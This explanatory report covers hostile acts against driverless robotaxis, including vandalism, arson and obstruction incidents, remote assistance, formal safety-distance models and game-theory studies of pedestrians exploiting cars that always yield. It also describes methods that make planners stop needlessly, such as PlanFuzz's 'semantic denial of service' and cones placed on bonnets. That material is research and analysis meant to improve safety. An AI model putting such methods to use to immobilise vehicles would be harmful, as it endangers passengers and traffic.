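# Hostile acts against self-driving taxis and the limits of safety assurance

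## What is a hostile act against a robotaxi?

A robotaxi is a ride-hailing car that carries passengers with no human driver on board. Riders order it through an app, and an automated driving system drives it. This system is the hardware and software that perceive the road, plan a path and control the car. Press and police accounts of attacks mostly concern Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In February 2026 Waymo had 3,000 cars and gave over 400,000 rides a week, according to its blog post *Advice, not control* (2026). Zoox, an Amazon company, and Tesla run rival services. Cruise, a General Motors company, was an early competitor in San Francisco until it suspended operations after a crash that seriously injured a woman in autumn 2023.

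People have blocked robotaxis, put traffic cones on them, slashed their tyres and burned them. A "hostile actor" is anyone who deliberately interferes with the car, its passengers or its data. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) examines real mishaps to find gaps in safety terminology. Its examples include robotaxis that strayed onto closed roads or into emergency scenes, and mass strandings in which many cars stopped at once. Such mishaps can happen without the deliberate interference that defines a hostile act. A stranded car looks much the same to a bystander whether its software failed or a protester immobilised it. But an attacker can learn what worked, repeat it, film it and show others how, so the past frequency of an attack is a poor guide to its future frequency.

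### One trip, step by step

During a trip, the driving system repeats four steps many times a second. The first is perception, in which software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to work out what is around the car, such as a cyclist or a parked van, and the position and speed of each object. Prediction then estimates where the moving objects could be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed that make progress towards the destination, follow the traffic rules and keep clear of the predicted positions. Control converts that path into steering, braking and acceleration.

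Suppose a man holding a hammer steps off the kerb ahead of the car and stays there. Perception detects a pedestrian, prediction allows for him walking further into the lane, planning produces a stop, and control applies the brakes. A fraction of a second later the loop runs again with nearly the same input and output. The software can do all of this without establishing why he is standing there. A human driver would look at his face or the hammer, and might reverse.

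A robotaxi's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions its developers designed it for. A company might include mapped city streets but exclude heavy snow. When the car cannot or should not continue the trip, it enters a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. Several operators told US Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars do this, typically by pulling off to the side of the road, when contact with remote staff fails or lags too much. Their answers appear in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's investigation of seven companies, which began in February 2026.

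Those remote staff provide remote assistance, which means they advise the car over a data link without steering or braking it directly. Waymo's agents respond to requests from the driving system, which can use or reject their answers, and they do not watch the cars continuously. About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Only a team in the United States that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped Waymo, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), a Reuters report. Tesla's staff can also take control and drive the car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their staff step in, so outsiders cannot judge how much a normal trip depends on them.

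A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that the car can carry passengers in a particular city. Narrower claims, for instance about pedestrians or brake failure, support it, each with its own test results or road data. The stated use matters because miles driven in ordinary traffic don't show, without further argument, that the car is safe around people who want it to fail.

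### Five kinds of interference

Hostile acts differ in what the attacker does to the car, how much skill that takes and who could get hurt.

| Kind | What the attacker wants | Skill needed | Who is in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Obstruction**: keeping the car from moving with a body, an object or another vehicle | To protest, to annoy, or to reach the people inside | None | Passengers who cannot leave; anyone stuck behind, including an ambulance crew's patient |
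| **Provocation**: driving or walking so as to force braking, swerving or a crash | Right of way, amusement, sometimes a collision | Ordinary driving or walking | Passengers, the provoker, traffic close behind |
| **Physical damage**: graffiti, broken glass, slashed tyres, fire | To deface or destroy the car | Little or none | Anyone inside; bystanders and firefighters if the battery burns |
| **Deception**: blinding a sensor, or feeding the system a false signal or instruction | To make the car stop, or drive wrongly | None to cover a sensor; specialist knowledge to forge a signal | Passengers and everyone near the car |
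| **Intrusion**: breaking into the software or the fleet's data links | Data, disruption or control | High | Potentially riders in many cars at once, and people whose data the company holds |

Real incidents tend to mix these. A crowd that surrounds a car has obstructed it before anyone takes out a spray can.

Obstruction of robotaxis on public roads is well documented. In 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel placed cones on the bonnets of Cruise cars to protest against the fleet's arrival, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo robotaxi vandalism spree filmed by gang on cellphones* (2024). *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018), a survey, had already suggested that some people might step in front of driverless cars to interrupt them, much as people had pestered robots in shopping malls.

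The evidence for provocation is more mixed. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) cites field trials in which pedestrians and other drivers forced automated cars to give way, or threw rocks at them. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, people in several American cities have reportedly tried to run Waymo cars off the road. Milder behaviour is harder to classify. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one rider in China complained that other cars dare to cut in front because the robotaxi does not compete for its lane. That may be plain impatience, which human drivers also meet every day, and "hostile" would be too strong a word for it. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) showed "right-of-way bullying" in an online experiment with a simplified driving task. This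 is evidence that people will bully an automated car when nobody can get hurt, but it does not show how many would do so in real traffic.

An attacker can block a self-driving car's sensors or deceive them. Blocking is the cruder method and has happened on the street. In 2024, a San Francisco man tried to cover the sensors of a stopped self-driving car with passengers inside, which effectively disabled it, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. Deceiving the car, known as spoofing, means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that the system processes as real. The published demonstrations of spoofing come from researchers' experiments.

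Operators' statements about intrusion mostly describe design. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote on behalf of Aurora, a driverless truck company, that neither its staff nor outsiders can remotely control a truck on the road, because the system does not allow remote steering, braking or acceleration. If the design is as he describes it, an intruder on the remote link could at worst send bad advice, which the system should reject when it is unsafe. His letter includes no test results to support this. Tesla's link presumably gives an intruder more to target, because it has to carry driving commands.

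### Three attacks on property

The best-documented attacks are the least sophisticated. On the evening of 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations, a crowd surrounded a Waymo in the 700 block of Jackson Street in San Francisco's Chinatown. People graffitied it, smashed its windows and threw a firework inside, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxi vandalized, set ablaze in San Francisco’s Chinatown* (2024). One video showed someone breaking the glass with a skateboard while the rooftop sensors kept turning. Police put the group at 10 to 15 people, according to KTVU's *Waymo vandalism in San Francisco Chinatown pinned on teen, charges forthcoming*.

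The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Autonomous Vehicle Arson Update 24-034* (2024) gives the official account. Officers arrived at about 8:50 p.m. and found the empty car in flames. They received no reports of injuries. Investigators concluded that it was arson, identified a 14-year-old boy as the suspect and searched his home on 27 March. The district attorney then filed charges. The motive was unclear at the time, and the update does not give one. It also contains nothing to support a link between the fire and local anger about the Cruise crash a few months earlier, although commentators could easily make that connection.

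The Los Angeles burnings of 8 June 2025 took place during protests against federal immigration raids. Time (2025), drawing on local reporting, said protesters approached a parked row of Waymo cars, smashed the windows, slashed the tyres, sprayed slogans against the immigration agency on them and set them alight. Fortune (2025) reported at least four cars on fire, while CBS News' *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles* (2025) described the charred remains of five. Mathews (2025), in *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*, cited a company representative's count of at least six, but that count covered all damaged cars, whether or not they burned. The safest reading is probably that five cars burned and at least six were damaged.

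No riders or Waymo employees were hurt, and the company said passengers had got out before the vandalism began. Waymo pulled its cars from downtown and kept serving the rest of the city. It declined to give a figure for the loss, but Mathews also reported analysts' estimates of $150,000 to $200,000 per car, which would put the loss on five burned cars between $750,000 and $1 million.

The fires endangered people who had nothing to do with the cars. Heat can send a damaged lithium-ion battery into thermal runaway, a self-sustaining reaction. In Los Angeles, thermal runaway raised temperatures above 1,000 degrees Celsius and released hydrogen fluoride, a gas that burns the lungs, according to Scientific American's *Thermal Runaway Explains Why Waymo Cars Burned So Completely* (2025). Police warned the public to stay away from the area for that reason.

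Waymo told CBS News that it did not believe anyone had targeted its cars intentionally and that they "happened to be present during the protests". Waymo may well be right about the motive, since the slogans were about immigration enforcement and protesters also damaged rental scooters. But setting fire to a parked car is deliberate, so the burnings count as hostile acts whatever the protesters thought about automation.

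The East Hollywood attack involved one man. At around 1:35 p.m. on Saturday 11 July 2026, police answered a call about a shirtless man on top of a car at Sunset Boulevard and Edgemont Street, according to MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026). The caller said he was vandalising the windscreen, and a bystander's video showed him pulling devices off the roof. Officers arrested him on suspicion of vandalism. Traffic on Sunset Boulevard stopped around the car, according to International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo*, which also reported that by Monday it was still unclear whether anyone had been inside, why he did it, or what charges he would face.

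Less serious cases are more common in the record, and a few people account for a surprisingly large share of them. Between 24 and 26 June 2024, somebody slashed the tyres of 20 driverless cars in San Francisco, and police attributed all 20 cases to one 36-year-old, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Makes Arrest in Serial Vandalism Case Involving Autonomous Vehicles 24-072* (2024). Police said the suspect also slashed the tyres of an overdue rental car and of the tow truck that came to collect it, then vandalised five occupied vehicles along the Embarcadero, so it is hard to see this as a campaign against robots. That September, vandals spray-painted three Waymo cars in the Mission district in under two hours, at least one with a passenger inside. In August 2025, prosecutors charged one man with four counts of vandalism, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's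 *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025).

### Why nobody can give a rate

Nobody appears to publish a count of attacks on robotaxis. The nearest official source is the crash data that companies file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The newspaper breaks these down by the type of vehicle involved and by what the Waymo was doing, but neither breakdown shows whether a crash was deliberate. Crash data also leaves out attacks that involve no crash, such as spraying paint on a stationary car. Waymo's own safety charts sort events by crash type and injury, so they do not identify attacks either.

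Incident reports cannot establish the rate of attacks on robotaxis, because only the mileage is public. Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and add about 4 million a week, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. The number of attacks would have to come from news stories, police files and volunteer databases, which include only what somebody filmed or reported. The AI Incident Database's entry for a May 2026 attack in San Francisco, for example, rests on a single press report. Police files miss cases too. In Denver, police and company officials linked one man to at least 30 eggings, of which Waymo's investigators reported seven. The total also depends on what counts as a single attack, since the tyre slashings of June 2024 could be counted as 20 attacks or one.

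More reports over time would not show that hostility is growing, because the fleet is growing too. A Waymo spokesperson called one attack on a car with passengers a "rare occurrence", according to The Star, but gave no number. She may be right, but a risk that seems negligible to a single passenger can still add up to many attacks. At 400,000 rides a week, one attack per 100,000 rides would mean about 200 attacks a year.

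## Why does the car stop and stay stopped?

A robotaxi stops for a person in the road because its planner rejects every path that risks touching them. It stays stopped because the planner repeats that check and gets the same result each time. How long the person has stood there probably makes little difference, though companies have not published enough to settle that.

### From detection to a request for help

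The clearest account of how a self-driving car plans its actions comes from open-source driving systems, because outsiders can read their code. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner with three layers. Route planning chooses the roads. Behavioural planning decides whether to cruise, stop, turn or change lane, and local planning turns that decision into an exact path and speed. In 2022 the behavioural layer generally consisted of hand-written rules, though some companies may since have replaced parts of it with learned models.

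Suppose the man with the hammer is standing in the lane ahead. A planner of this kind would handle him roughly as follows:

1. Perception detects him, and prediction marks out where he could go. For somebody standing still, that is a small patch of road on every side of him.
2. The planner adds a safety margin and tests possible paths against the result. Apollo, an open-source system from the Chinese company Baidu, trims the lane by a margin around each stationary obstacle and compares the remaining width with the width of the car. If the car does not fit, the software marks the lane as blocked.
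3. The planner looks for a way round, for instance through the next lane, which has to pass checks of its own. If every option fails, the car brakes.
4. The car waits and runs the loop again. If it still has no path, it can ask a remote agent for help.

Companies have disclosed the most about the end of this sequence. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, its car asks a remote agent for help when a situation is ambiguous, even if it could confidently proceed. An answer takes seconds on average, and the car usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. The agent sees live feeds from the outside cameras, which can be rewound, and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). Usually the car asks a question, such as which lane a row of cones is meant to close, and the agent answers it. In the hardest cases, the agent proposes a path.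 The car may still determine that stopping is safest, and then it either drives on later by itself or waits for roadside staff to retrieve it.

This arrangement is little help when a man is blocking the car. The agent can propose a path, but the car should refuse any path that would hit him. Waymo has built a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, but only to get it off a fast road and onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. Tesla's staff have more options. They can nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards, or drive it remotely, which Tesla calls a last resort.

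In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, safety researcher Philip Koopman disputes Waymo's account of the agents' role, arguing that they are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote operators. He has a point, since someone who proposes a path influences where the car goes. But Waymo says the car can reject the proposed path, which is what matters when a person is blocking the road.

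Company policy can also keep the car stopped. Griffith reported in the New York Times that self-driving cars are designed to stop when a person is nearby, and that Waymo told passengers under attack it would not direct their car away while someone stood close to it.

The rest of this explanation is inferred, because Waymo withheld its operating procedures and "specific system boundaries" from the senator as confidential. Outsiders don't know how wide its safety margins are, how long a car waits before it requests help, or whether the software ever treats a hostile pedestrian differently from a confused one. Open-source code shows how a planner can work, and this fits what people see on the street, but it doesn't prove that Waymo's planner works the same way.

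### How much room a careful car keeps

Any planner needs a rule for how close is too close. The best-known published rule comes from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which expresses the legal duty of care mathematically. A careful driver allows for reasonable mistakes by other people but not for the worst thing they could do, because nobody could drive if they had to allow for that.

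For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

where

- $d_{\min}$ is the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car;
- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
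- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, before it starts to brake;
- $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- $b_{\min}$ is the weakest braking the rear car will then apply;
- $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking it expects from the front car;
- the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, because the front car also moves forward while it slows down.

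Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, might accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The terms come to 7.5 + 0.375 + 34.03 − 14.06, or about 27.8 metres.

A rear car that keeps this gap, and responds in time whenever the gap gets too short, will never hit the car in front. The proof is by induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance. Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the car brakes until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped, and a stopped car may not set off while the distance is unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, which is software that checks proofs mechanically, to confirm that no collisions occur.

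The guarantee no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than $b_{\max}$. A developer could assume that the front car might stop instantly, but that removes the last term and increases the gap in this example to 41.9 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because it would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to set the assumed values.

The rule against setting off also lets a pedestrian hold a car indefinitely, because it has no time limit. In one of the paper's examples, a car must be able to respond and stop without coming within 50 centimetres of someone standing on a residential road. With the figures above, a stationary car needs about 66 centimetres to set off and stop again, so it could not move forward if someone stood less than about 1.2 metres ahead. RSS would let the car reverse away from the person if the road behind were clear, but a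 second person standing behind the car would prevent that too.

If a hostile driver swerves in from the next lane, 10 metres ahead of the robotaxi, and brakes at 8 m/s², the gap is 17.8 metres too short, but the robotaxi did not cause that. While the cars were in separate lanes, the sideways distance kept them safe. Under RSS, the first duty therefore falls on the hostile driver, who should stop moving across. The robotaxi's first duty is only to avoid moving towards him.

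When the hostile driver ignores his duty, the robotaxi must brake or swerve to avoid the crash if it can do so without causing a different one. The hostile driver needs 14.1 metres to stop, so the robotaxi has 24.1 metres of road in which to brake or swerve.

| What the robotaxi does | Distance it needs to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates for 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s² (the worst case in the formula) | 41.9 m | Crash |
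| Holds its speed for 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s² | 35.6 m | Crash at about 35 km/h |
| Holds its speed for 0.5 s, then brakes at 8 m/s² | 21.6 m | Stops 2.5 m short |

The robotaxi can escape, so the model requires it to brake hard. But if the driver cuts in at 7 metres, even the hardest braking in the table is not quite enough. Unless the robotaxi can swerve into free space, it hits his car, and its passengers are in a crash even though it broke no rule and bears no responsibility under RSS.

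Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes a crash, because they acknowledge that no car can be guaranteed never to be in one. In their example, a car on a busy motorway with vehicles on every side can do nothing if another driver decides to hit it. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later paper on their RSS model, states that the formal guarantee applies when all road users comply with RSS. A hostile driver does not comply, so the guarantee does not cover that case.

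### What the car may assume about other drivers

To use RSS, someone must decide that 8 m/s² is the hardest braking worth expecting. IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers such assumptions. For a set of scenarios, it defines a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that developers must consider when they build a safety model. The scope statement on the IEEE working group's page (*WG*) excludes errors in perception and prediction, and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

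The assumptions concern how other road users move. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) shows how a developer might apply them. The researchers defined driving scenarios, chose the quantities that mattered for safety in each, and expressed the assumptions as upper or lower bounds on motion. They then took the values for these bounds from a dataset of road users' movements. IEEE (2024) has since issued separate guidance, IEEE 3321, on how to choose and validate such values.

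The scope statement does not mention deliberate provocation, but the bounds describe motion, so a driver's motive should not matter. If the bound on braking is 8 m/s², it covers a driver who brakes at 7 m/s² but not one who brakes at 9 m/s², whether the driver is provoking the car or avoiding a dog. However, if a developer derives the bounds from data on ordinary traffic, the bounds will cover hostile manoeuvres only as far as ordinary drivers make the same ones.

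A stunt arguably becomes reasonably foreseeable, at least to a degree, once videos of it have spread widely online. The standard's published scope does not require anyone to include such provocation, but the standard sets only a minimum, so a developer is free to add it. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers.

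A man who blocks a car by standing still stays within any plausible limit on motion. The car correctly predicts that he will stay there but still cannot leave. The standard does not help because it does not prescribe how the automated car should behave. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out this omission and adds that the standard has no procedure for assessing conformity and cannot guarantee that two conforming vehicles are safe around each other.

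### Planners that stop for harmless objects

A car has good reason to stop for a person in its lane. Wan and colleagues asked whether an attacker could make a car stop unnecessarily, using only ordinary objects and road users that left its way clear. They called the result a "semantic denial of service", by analogy with attacks that make a website unavailable. The software runs normally but makes such a cautious decision that the trip fails.

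The researchers tested three behavioural planners from two open-source systems, Apollo and Autoware. Their tool, PlanFuzz, is a fuzzer, a program that feeds software many varied inputs to find one that makes it behave incorrectly. Excessive caution was hard to tell from sensible caution, so the researchers wrote rules for when a planner should carry on, for example when every added object is off the road and the lane is free. PlanFuzz generated objects that obeyed those rules, measured how close each one came to changing the planner's decision, and used the results to choose what to try next. It started from 11,912 recorded situations across eight driving scenarios.

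PlanFuzz found nine previously unknown flaws, and all three planners had at least one. Seven flaws could make the car stop permanently. An eighth could keep it from reaching its destination, and the ninth could trigger an emergency stop. In the comparison tests, PlanFuzz needed 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, while a general-purpose fuzzer found none of them in 24 hours.

The team then ran three of the attacks in a simulator against the full driving software. In one, the car stopped about 10 metres before cardboard boxes outside its lane and was still there half an hour later. In another, parked bicycles held the car at an empty junction. In the third, a car following behind kept it from ever changing lane. To check the first attack physically, the researchers drove a sensor-equipped car by hand through a marked lane in a car park and fed the recording to Autoware. The software detected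 the roadside objects correctly and produced a stop decision in every frame.

Only one of the nine flaws looked like a programming mistake. Three came from safety margins that were too wide, and five from rules that wrongly predicted what a nearby vehicle, pedestrian or parked bicycle was about to do. These eight are awkward to fix. Shrinking a margin, for example, may remove protection that someone needs. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that change with speed, since a slow car needs less room, but leave their design to future work.

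The results are strong evidence about those versions of Apollo and Autoware but weaker evidence about commercial robotaxis, because Wan and colleagues had no access to the robotaxis' code. They do describe a video in which cones trapped a Waymo for more than 10 minutes, although the cones did not block the road. The car called remote staff twice, which made matters worse, and a roadside team eventually retrieved it. The car's display showed the objects correctly, so the researchers suspected the planner, but Waymo gave no official cause.

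In 2023, Safe Street Rebel protesters deliberately put traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise cars, and each car stayed put until somebody took the cone off. *Too Afraid to Drive* describes attacks that use objects off the road, for which a human driver would not stop. A human driver would stop for a cone on the bonnet, but would then get out and remove it. The car's sensors most likely registered an object touching its front, which left no forward path free of contact, though Cruise's planner was never open to inspection. The protesters showed that people can exploit a cautious car without any technical skill.

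According to a later theoretical paper, *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, testers have lacked a principled way to choose situations for behavioural tests so that all the systems that pass will also be safe together. The paper gives a formal account of which systems should pass such tests. Because it concerns joint safety, it does not explain how to fix a planner that freezes beside a cardboard box.

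### When stopping is the hazard

All this caution rests on the assumption that a stopped car is safe, which is reasonable for one car on a quiet street. Wan and colleagues list cases where it fails: an emergency stop on a motorway exit, a blocked fire station, or a stationary car that forces others into the oncoming lane. Two days in San Francisco tested the assumption on a much larger scale, with no attacker involved on either day.

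On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) described the consequences to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed and wait for the answer. This worked for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars sat at junctions in already disordered streets. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

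Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. The commission counts stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, and these cars logged 1,593 of them. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most about 60 ended with someone retrieving it by hand. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops for ordinary congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour, which seems fair. But Waymo also says the queue for remote confirmation was one cause of cars standing at junctions.

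Even if a team as large as the one Waymo reported in February, about 70 agents, had worked only on San Francisco, each agent would have had about 12 of those 829 cars. That many agents can keep up when cars need help one at a time, but in a power cut hundreds of cars request help at once and a queue forms. Anyone who could deliberately trigger that many requests would presumably cause the same queue.

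Waymo says it now has an alert for sudden surges in such requests and can tell its cars when a district has lost power, so that they send fewer. Zoox told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can take robotaxis out of service or bring in more staff. Interiano wrote that an Aurora truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. These designs are sensible, but the letters include no results from a test at the scale of the December blackout.

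The stall of 4 July 2026 is harder to assess. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transport secretary about it. He said that Waymo cars struggled as crowds and traffic grew, and that by the end of the fireworks autonomous vehicles were stuck in travel lanes and had brought traffic to a standstill. He wanted companies to prove that they can keep people moving before they deploy. Uber, which competes with Waymo for riders, also blamed it. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup games and the Super Bowl. Its statement gave no technical cause, and the roads were congested anyway, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the jam the cars caused.

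Both events show that a stop that is safe for one car can become a hazard when many cars stop together. Neither shows that stopping was the wrong choice for any particular car, since driving blindly through a dark junction or a holiday crowd could have been far worse. The events also show that the remedy often depends on a human with access to the controls. When a Waymo was in the way at a shooting in Austin, a police officer got in and drove it clear, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Waymo knows of two cases in which first responders moved its cars during the December blackout.

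*Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city's emergency crews have moved many stalled robotaxis this way. In January 2026 the city had not finished reviewing the blackout, so it had drawn no final conclusions about harm. But the agency was already worried about robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals, because police and firefighters cannot drive them out of the way and would have to tow them.

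## Do people exploit a car that always yields?

People take advantage of a car that always yields, at least in online games and driving simulators. The evidence from real roads is weaker. It mostly concerns drivers who cut in, and it rarely shows whether they knew the car was driverless.

### What it costs to step out

Suppose a pedestrian wants to cross in front of an approaching car. Crossing now instead of waiting is worth $b$ to her. She thinks there is a chance $q$ that the car will fail to yield, and a collision would cost her $H$. On average she gains by stepping out when

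$$b > qH$$

In an invented example, a pedestrian deciding whether to step out in front of a self-driving taxi values the time saved at $0.10, which is 24 seconds at $15 an hour, and puts the cost of a collision at $10 million. If she thinks the chance of the car failing to yield is one in a million, stepping out has an expected cost of $10, a hundred times the benefit, so she waits. If she thinks the chance is one in a billion, the expected cost is $0.01 and she goes. The break-even point is one in 100 million.

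The more a pedestrian trusts a car to stop, the less she needs to gain before she steps out in front of it. This holds even though nobody calculates the odds at the kerb or can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk by looking at a car. Her decision depends on what she believes about the car, so a very safe car won't change how people cross until they recognise and trust it.

Braking distance also limits how far people can exploit a car that always yields. However cautious its software is, a moving car will hit someone who steps out too close in front of it.

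### Chicken at the crossing

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applied this game to a pedestrian and a car at a crossing. Each player can go or give way. The payoffs below are invented to match the example above.

| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian steps out** | She gains $0.10; the car loses a few seconds | Collision: she loses $10 million, and the car's operator also loses heavily |
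| **Pedestrian waits** | She gains nothing; the car loses a few seconds | She gains nothing; the car loses no time |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. If each player picks a single move, this game has two equilibria. Either the pedestrian goes and the car gives way, or the car goes and the pedestrian gives way. Which one occurs depends on what each player expects the other to do.

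Millard-Ball (2016) explains in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of his argument, that pedestrians usually yield to human drivers, even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. When he replaced the human driver with a self-driving car, the pedestrian went first and won, according to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*. If the car always gives way, the right-hand column of the table no longer applies, and stepping out is the pedestrian's best choice.

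Millard-Ball remarks that a good way to win a game of chicken is to behave like a sociopath who would rather die than swerve. A self-driving car cannot do that, while a pedestrian gains by seeming unpredictable. He expected self-driving cars to be slow in dense city centres, but he did not see this purely as a problem. Planners could put up fences and enforce jaywalking laws, or they could accept the change and design streets around pedestrians.

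His game has a single move, whereas real encounters unfold over several seconds. Fox, Camara, Markkula and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, therefore divided the approach into turns. In this model, called Sequential Chicken, a car and a pedestrian head for the same point along a line of squares. On each turn both choose at the same moment to move slowly (one square) or fast (two squares). They cannot steer or signal. Every turn costs time, and if neither slows down enough they collide, which costs far more. The value of any position is

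$$v_{y,x} = v\begin{pmatrix} v_{y-1,\,x-1} & v_{y-1,\,x-2} \\ v_{y-2,\,x-1} & v_{y-2,\,x-2} \end{pmatrix}$$

where

- $y$ and $x$ are the numbers of squares that the car and the pedestrian still have to cover;
- each $v$ inside the brackets is the pair of payoffs the players can expect from the position they reach next;
- the $v$ outside the brackets means the value of that two-by-two game when both play their equilibrium strategies.

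A computer solves the game by working backwards from its possible endings. In the solution, both players choose at random, with probabilities that depend on their positions. Each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but is never certain to yield. Fox and colleagues concluded that, when position is the only signal, optimal play must include some chance of a collision.

A simplified version with one turn shows why. Giving way costs a player $T$ seconds, and a collision is as bad as losing $C$ seconds. If the car refuses to give way with probability $p$, the pedestrian loses $pC$ on average by going and $T$ by waiting. The two are equal when

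$$p = \frac{T}{C}$$

If a pedestrian loses 2 seconds by waiting and considers a collision as bad as losing 2 million seconds, the car has to fail to yield only once in a million encounters to make waiting as attractive as going. But if the car always yields, the pedestrian loses nothing by going and still loses 2 seconds by waiting. Anyone who knows this and wants the space will take it, so the car moves only when nobody else wants to. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

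In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) call deliberate collisions an "undesirable and unethical solution" and propose smaller penalties, applied more often. In the one-turn version of their game, if the penalty is only as bad as losing 20 seconds, the car has to refuse to yield in one encounter out of ten.

### Punishing bullies on a one-lane bridge

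Cooper and his colleagues at Brown University tested the problem and a possible solution in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*. They built an online game in which a person and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer had the right of way. On each turn, a player could move forward, stay put or back up.

The researchers recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant played 20 rounds and started closer to the bridge than the car in half of them. Participants earned $0.13 per round, minus $0.01 for every two seconds they took to cross. A participant "bullied" the car by forcing it to back off the bridge when it had the right of way, or by blocking it until the 26-second round ran out.

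For the 18 people in the control group, the car followed the right-of-way rules but always backed off to avoid a collision. For the other 37, it did the same until someone bullied it, then punished that person in the next round. If the person behaved fairly in that round, the car went back to cooperating.

The punishment takes its name from Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower chooses the best reply. The car, as leader, solves

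$$\max_{\pi_A} V_A(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_B(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)) \le \theta$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the car's strategy and $M(\pi_A)$ is the person's best reply to it. The expected payoffs are $V_A$ for the car and $V_B$ for the person, and $\theta$ is a cap on the person's payoff. The car therefore maximizes its own expected payoff while keeping the person's at or below $\theta$.

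With no cap, the car's best strategy was to take the bridge first every time. The harshest punishment would have been to block the person forever. The researchers set the cap at $0.02, which made the car drive onto the bridge, hold the person up for 18 seconds and then finish crossing. The car also sounded its horn while someone was bullying it and throughout each punishment round.

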